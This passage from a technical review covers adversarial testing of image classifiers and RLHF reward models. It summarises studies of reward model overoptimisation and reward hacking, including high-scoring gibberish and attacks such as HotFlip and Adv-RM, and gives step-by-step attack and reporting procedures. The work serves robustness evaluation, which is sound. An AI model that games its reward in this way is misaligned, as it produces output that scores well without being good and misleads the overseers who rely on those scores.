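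The standard account of how optimisation spoils a reward comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller ones on its preferences, optimised the small ones and watched the large one's score. It rose at first and then fell. They measured how far the optimised language model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. With d as the square root of that divergence, the true score followed

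d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method.

Reinforcement learning can move a language model's output distribution much further than best-of-N sampling can. Choosing the best of N responses gives a KL divergence from the original distribution of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. A language model would essentially never write TOMPA's gibberish in 16 ordinary attempts, so the gibberish poses little risk to a developer who only uses best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence limits how far the distribution moves, and TOMPA ran without one. Its success shows what an optimiser could find without that penalty, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether ordinary RLHF finds it too.

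The Tamber group ran RLHF on language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, using reward models with and without the combined adversarial training. The language models trained with the adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting 8-billion-parameter models on 1,774 prompts, with scores from −2 to 2.

| KL penalty | Hardened model preferred | Tie | Ordinary model preferred | Average score |
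|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |

Both differences are statistically significant but small. Language models trained on the ordinary reward model also beat the untrained starting model, by 0.29 and 0.21. In the attack tests, that reward model's 3-billion-parameter counterpart had failed in more than 93% of cases under every editing attack. RLHF can therefore work even when attacks on the reward model have a very high success rate, at least for one pass through the prompts with a KL penalty.

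These runs cannot show which attack was the best predictor, because Tamber and colleagues trained language models only with reward models that had the combined defence, not with ones hardened against HotFlip or injection alone. They also found no significant difference between the medium and strong versions of the combined defence. If robustness to attack translated directly into better training, the strong version should have produced better results, but it was also slightly less accurate on ordinary preferences, which may have offset the benefit.

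Adv-RM provides the closest link between an attack and reward hacking. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the failures it found to the training data, trained a new reward model, attacked that one and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. In RLHF on real preference data, language models trained on the resulting reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinarily trained reward model. In the simulation, the best quality reached during training rose only a little, and the main benefit was that quality held up after its peak.

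An attack's success rate is an unreliable guide to how useful its examples are as training data. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with RRM, an existing method that adds training pairs in which one response belongs to a different prompt. These mismatched pairs had a 0% success rate as an attack, because the reward model already handled them correctly. Training on them still made RLHF considerably more stable, though less so than Adv-RM did. Adding more than about 1,000 of the failures Adv-RM found to the training data made the final language model worse, which the researchers attribute to the failures being too similar to one another.

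REFORM provides less evidence on this question than its range of tests suggests. Pathmanathan and Huang used their reward model for best-of-16 selection, reinforcement learning and building a preference dataset, and found that quality held steady or improved slightly in each case. But best-of-16 selection puts very little optimization pressure on the reward model, and their reinforcement learning used early stopping, which tends to end a run before serious reward hacking begins.

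Across these studies, attacks that trained a language model against the reward came closest to predicting reward hacking. Gradient-guided token search correctly flagged Skywork-1.5B but missed Qwen-7B. Nobody has compared HotFlip results for a range of reward models with how soon each one is hacked, so we don't know whether HotFlip predicts hacking. Adv-RM has the best support, though it comes from one team's experiments. This is unsurprising, since a trained attacker can write anything that a language model in RLHF could write, and finds it through similar steps.

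This resemblance takes more compute to achieve. Training the Adv-RM attacker took about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, the same as the RLHF run whose outcome it was meant to predict. The full HotFlip search on a 3-billion-parameter reward model took about 24 hours on a single H100, a newer and faster chip.

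## Choosing a set of attacks and reporting the result

No single attack found every failure in classifiers or in reward models, so a tester needs several. It is sensible to start with the attack that takes the least compute and end with the one that takes the most human effort. Many of the steps below come from the 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following their checklist mechanically. An ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and one of the strongest defences Carlini's group knew of, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, does not satisfy them all.

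### A procedure for classifiers

The tester first defines the threat model and decides what accuracy under attack the intended use requires. The attacks should run on the version of the model that people will use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that models compressed to lower numerical precision have weaknesses that the originals lack.

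1. Run FGSM on every correctly classified input. If accuracy falls below the required level, stop, because further attacks can only lower it. Otherwise go on. High accuracy under FGSM never justifies stopping.
2. Run a strong iterated attack on the survivors, such as APGD with two losses and at least 10 random starts. Stop if accuracy falls below the required level. Otherwise double the number of steps, and go on only when doubling breaks no more inputs. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough, though some models have needed a million.
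3. Run a minimum-norm attack, such as DDN or FMN, on all the inputs, including those already broken. It should find an error on every input at some distance. If it doesn't, repair it. If it breaks many more inputs than step 2 at the same limit, go back and tune the iterated attack. Otherwise draw the distance curve and go on.
4. Run gradient-free attacks on the survivors. If they break inputs that the gradient attacks missed, treat the earlier figures as unreliable and go on to step 5. If they break none, the tester can stop when the purpose is a routine comparison of ordinary networks. A model with a special defence, or a public claim of robustness, still needs step 5.
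5. Build an attack for this particular model.

If the developer trained the model on PGD examples, step 2 needs a second attack that works differently, because the model may have overfitted to PGD. The basic iterative method would add little as the second attack, since it differs from PGD only in its starting point.

For step 4, Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one attack that uses the model's scores and one that uses only its predicted class. The Boundary Attack is an example of the second kind, and it moves along the decision boundary by trial and error. Such attacks can take more than 100,000 queries per input. For plain random sampling, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand points on each of about a hundred inputs. At 300,000 points each, this requires 30 million forward passes, which take about eight hours at 1,000 passes a second. If these attacks find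 no adversarial examples, that is weaker evidence of robustness for a model that makes random choices, because randomness defeats most gradient-free attacks too.

Step 5 depends on the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that complex defences often rely on one or two components, and that an attack on those alone can be simpler and stronger. Against several defences that try to detect adversarial inputs, they changed the input until its representation in an inner layer matched that of an ordinary image from another class, which left little difference for the detector to pick up.

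A new attack may fail because it doesn't work on any model. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise trying it first on a model known to be vulnerable. The tester can also switch off the defence, or fix its random choices to a single value, and check that the attack then succeeds. The tester can reasonably stop after testing every explanation for why the defence might fail, once further tuning no longer lowers accuracy.

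### What testing only the survivors saves and loses

A single error within the limit removes an input from the robust count, so steps 2 and 4 can skip inputs that are already broken. Suppose FGSM breaks 300 of 1,000 inputs, and the PGD attack that follows takes up to 2,000 passes per input. Running PGD on only the other 700 takes at most 1.4 million passes instead of 2 million. The actual reduction is usually smaller, because PGD can stop at its first success and would probably break most of those 300 inputs quickly.

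Skipping inputs that are already broken would save more computation with a minimum-norm attack, which can't stop early, but it would make the distance curve inaccurate. An FGSM success at a limit of 8/255 shows only that an error exists at that distance, and the nearest error might be at 1/255. If 200 of the 300 inputs have errors within 2/255, a curve that used the FGSM distances would still count all 200 as robust at 2/255. The median distance could also be too large.

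Running later attacks only on inputs that earlier attacks failed to break also hides faults in the later attacks. If the tester never runs PGD on the inputs that FGSM broke, nobody will notice if PGD fails on some of them. Running PGD on a random sample of 50 of those inputs takes little compute and helps catch such failures.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a tester runs each of three attacks at the same limit on the same 1,000 correctly classified inputs to see how the attacks overlap.

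| Attack | Inputs broken | New failures, in this order | Broken by no other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 300 | 300 | 2 |
| PGD | 520 | 230 | 15 |
| Minimum-norm | 540 | 30 | 30 |
| All three | 560 | 560 | 47 |

No attack succeeds on the other 440 inputs, so robust accuracy on all 1,000 is at most 44%. The best single attack would have given 46%. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each input before averaging, which gives the 44% figure.

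The last two columns differ because the attacks break many of the same inputs. PGD added 230 failures when it ran second, but the minimum-norm attack also broke 215 of those inputs, so dropping PGD would have lost only 15 failures. A report that gives only the new failures in order makes the early attacks look more necessary than they were. FGSM found very few failures that the other attacks missed, but the per-input results show that PGD failed on 10 of the inputs FGSM broke. PGD is an iterated attack, so it was weaker than it should have been.

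The 1,000 inputs are a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different figure. A 95% interval for this sampling error is

0.44 ± 1.96 · √(0.44 × 0.56 / 1,000) = 0.44 ± 0.031

or 40.9% to 47.1%. It describes how many inputs would survive these three attacks in the population that the sample came from. It does not cover failures that all three attacks missed. If errors exist within the limit on 100 of the 440 survivors, the true figure for the sample is 34%, well outside the interval.

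The overlap between attacks does not give a reliable estimate of how many inputs are vulnerable. PGD and the minimum-norm attack broke 502 of the same inputs. If their misses were independent, the estimated number of vulnerable inputs would be 520 × 540 / 502, or about 559, which is fewer than the tester has already found. Attacks that follow the same gradients tend to miss the same inputs, so the estimate is too low.

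Robust accuracy also depends on the starting sample. If the 1,000 correctly classified inputs came from a test set of 1,250, robust accuracy on the whole test set is at most 440/1,250, or 35.2%.

### A procedure for reward models

For a reward model, the tester begins with pairs of responses that the model ranks correctly and writes down which edits the attacks may make. The tester first makes one HotFlip replacement in each rejected response, choosing it from a short list of candidates that the reward model has rescored. If this reverses more rankings than the intended use allows, and people confirm on a sample that the edited responses are still worse, the tester can stop.

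Otherwise, the tester runs the full HotFlip search on the rankings that earlier attacks did not reverse, and doubles the number of steps or candidates until doubling reverses no more rankings. If nearly every search eventually succeeds, the number of steps a search needs is a better way to compare models than the success rate, as in the tests by Tamber and colleagues.

This search makes at most one edit per step, so recording the first success for each response is enough to produce a distance curve measured in edits. Skipping the responses that the first pass broke doesn't affect the curve, because if one replacement reverses a ranking, no later search can do it with fewer.

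The gradient-free check uses simple edits, along with replacements from a language model. If these attacks reverse rankings that HotFlip could not, the gradients may be misleading, or the attacks may allow edits that HotFlip does not. A random search over HotFlip's vocabulary, with the same number of candidates, helps separate the two explanations. If random choices do as well as HotFlip, the gradient is not helping.

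In the final step, the tester trains a language model to raise the reward, while an outside judge scores samples from several points in the run. If the reward keeps rising while the judged quality falls, the tester has found reward hacking and can stop. If both rise throughout, the result applies only to that amount of optimisation, which the tester should report as a number of steps and a KL divergence from the starting model.

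Comparing two reward models this way requires a common scale. Before training, Tamber and colleagues scored the starting model's responses with each reward model, then used the mean and standard deviation of those scores to normalise later rewards. A rise of 3 points on a reward model with a standard deviation of 1.5 then counts the same as a rise of 10 points on one with a standard deviation of 5, because both equal two standard deviations. They also showed their judge each pair of responses in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever response comes first.

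At least one training run should drop both the KL penalty and the readability requirement, because a test confined to fluent responses would probably miss the high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. They suggest adding such gibberish to a reward model's training data. Testing a reward model trained this way would also require a different search, as with a network trained on PGD examples.

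Sampling error is easier to underestimate for reward models because a test may attack several responses to the same prompt. Treating these attacks as independent can make the confidence interval too narrow. If the attacks on three responses to a prompt always succeeded or failed together, the correct interval would be about 1.7 times as wide. Tamber and colleagues attacked three responses per prompt and combined the results for each prompt before testing for statistical significance.

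The judge adds another source of error. Suppose attacks reverse 60% of rankings, and people confirm 40 of 50 sampled reversals as real errors. The confirmed share is 80%, give or take 11 percentage points, so real errors occur in an estimated 48% of rankings.

### What a reader should demand

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Limit, norm and input scale | A limit of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 is about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
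| Number of inputs and accuracy before the attack | The same failures give different rates with different denominators |
| Passes per input, steps and restarts | A short search can make a weak model look robust |
| Loss and step size | A poor choice of either can stall the attack |
| Library and version | Two versions of an attack can give different results |
| Result of every attack on every input | Readers can check the overlap and add attacks of their own |
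| Attacks that failed | Readers can see which explanations the tester has tried |
| For reward models: edit rules | A looser rule makes success easier |
| For reward models: judge of quality | A higher score may be deserved |
| For reward models: results of a trained policy | Token edits can miss what training would exploit |

The choice of library affects the results even for standard attacks. Pintor and colleagues found that AutoAttack returned the original input whenever it failed to find an adversarial example. If a tester then used its output to attack a second model, those unaltered images would make the second model look more robust than it is.

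Per-input results are usable only if the tester can match them across runs. Cinà and colleagues store each result under a code computed from the input, so the order of the inputs doesn't matter. They also point out that a success rate at one limit can't be compared directly with a median distance. A file of per-input distances lets readers calculate both.

Papers rarely report failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is one reason developers keep reusing old adaptive attacks unchanged, since they see the attack that worked but not how anyone arrived at it. Failures can be reported briefly. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks, with a sentence or two about similar attacks that gave similar results.

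They also ask developers to release their code and the exact weights they tested. When researchers re-evaluated the defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. If a model can refuse to classify suspicious inputs, the report should also show how many ordinary inputs it refuses.

The main result of the invented example could read: "Of 1,000 correctly classified inputs, 440 were still classified correctly under all three attacks at the stated limit. Robust accuracy on these inputs is at most 44%, with a 95% sampling interval of 40.9% to 47.1%. The interval does not account for failures that all three attacks missed."

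### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the closest thing to official guidance on these attacks, though it is voluntary and does not set out a test procedure. Vassilev and colleagues say that developers should try to break their own defences with strong adaptive attacks, and they refer readers to Tramèr and colleagues for how to design them. They also complain that results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. They want accuracy and robustness plotted together, since a defence may improve one while reducing the other.

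Vassilev and colleagues also describe a case that should make testers cautious about norm limits. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using gradients or any other optimisation. A model can pass every step above and still fail against such simple changes if the threat model leaves them out.

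In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on benchmark tests of language models, including how to analyse and report the results. According to NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication on statistical models, common ways of reporting benchmarks may not quantify uncertainty accurately. The same criticism applies to a robust accuracy published without an interval.

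In 2025, NIST also asked for comments on the outline of a general standard for AI testing, meant to work alongside international standards. A later draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. It covers statistical machine-learning models as well as language models (American National Standards Institute, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). NIST (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 6 October.

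The July best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) explicitly excludes adversarial probing, so testers still rely mainly on researchers' guidelines to choose gradient attacks. Carlini and colleagues dated their checklist 18 February 2019 and expected the most common mistakes to change.
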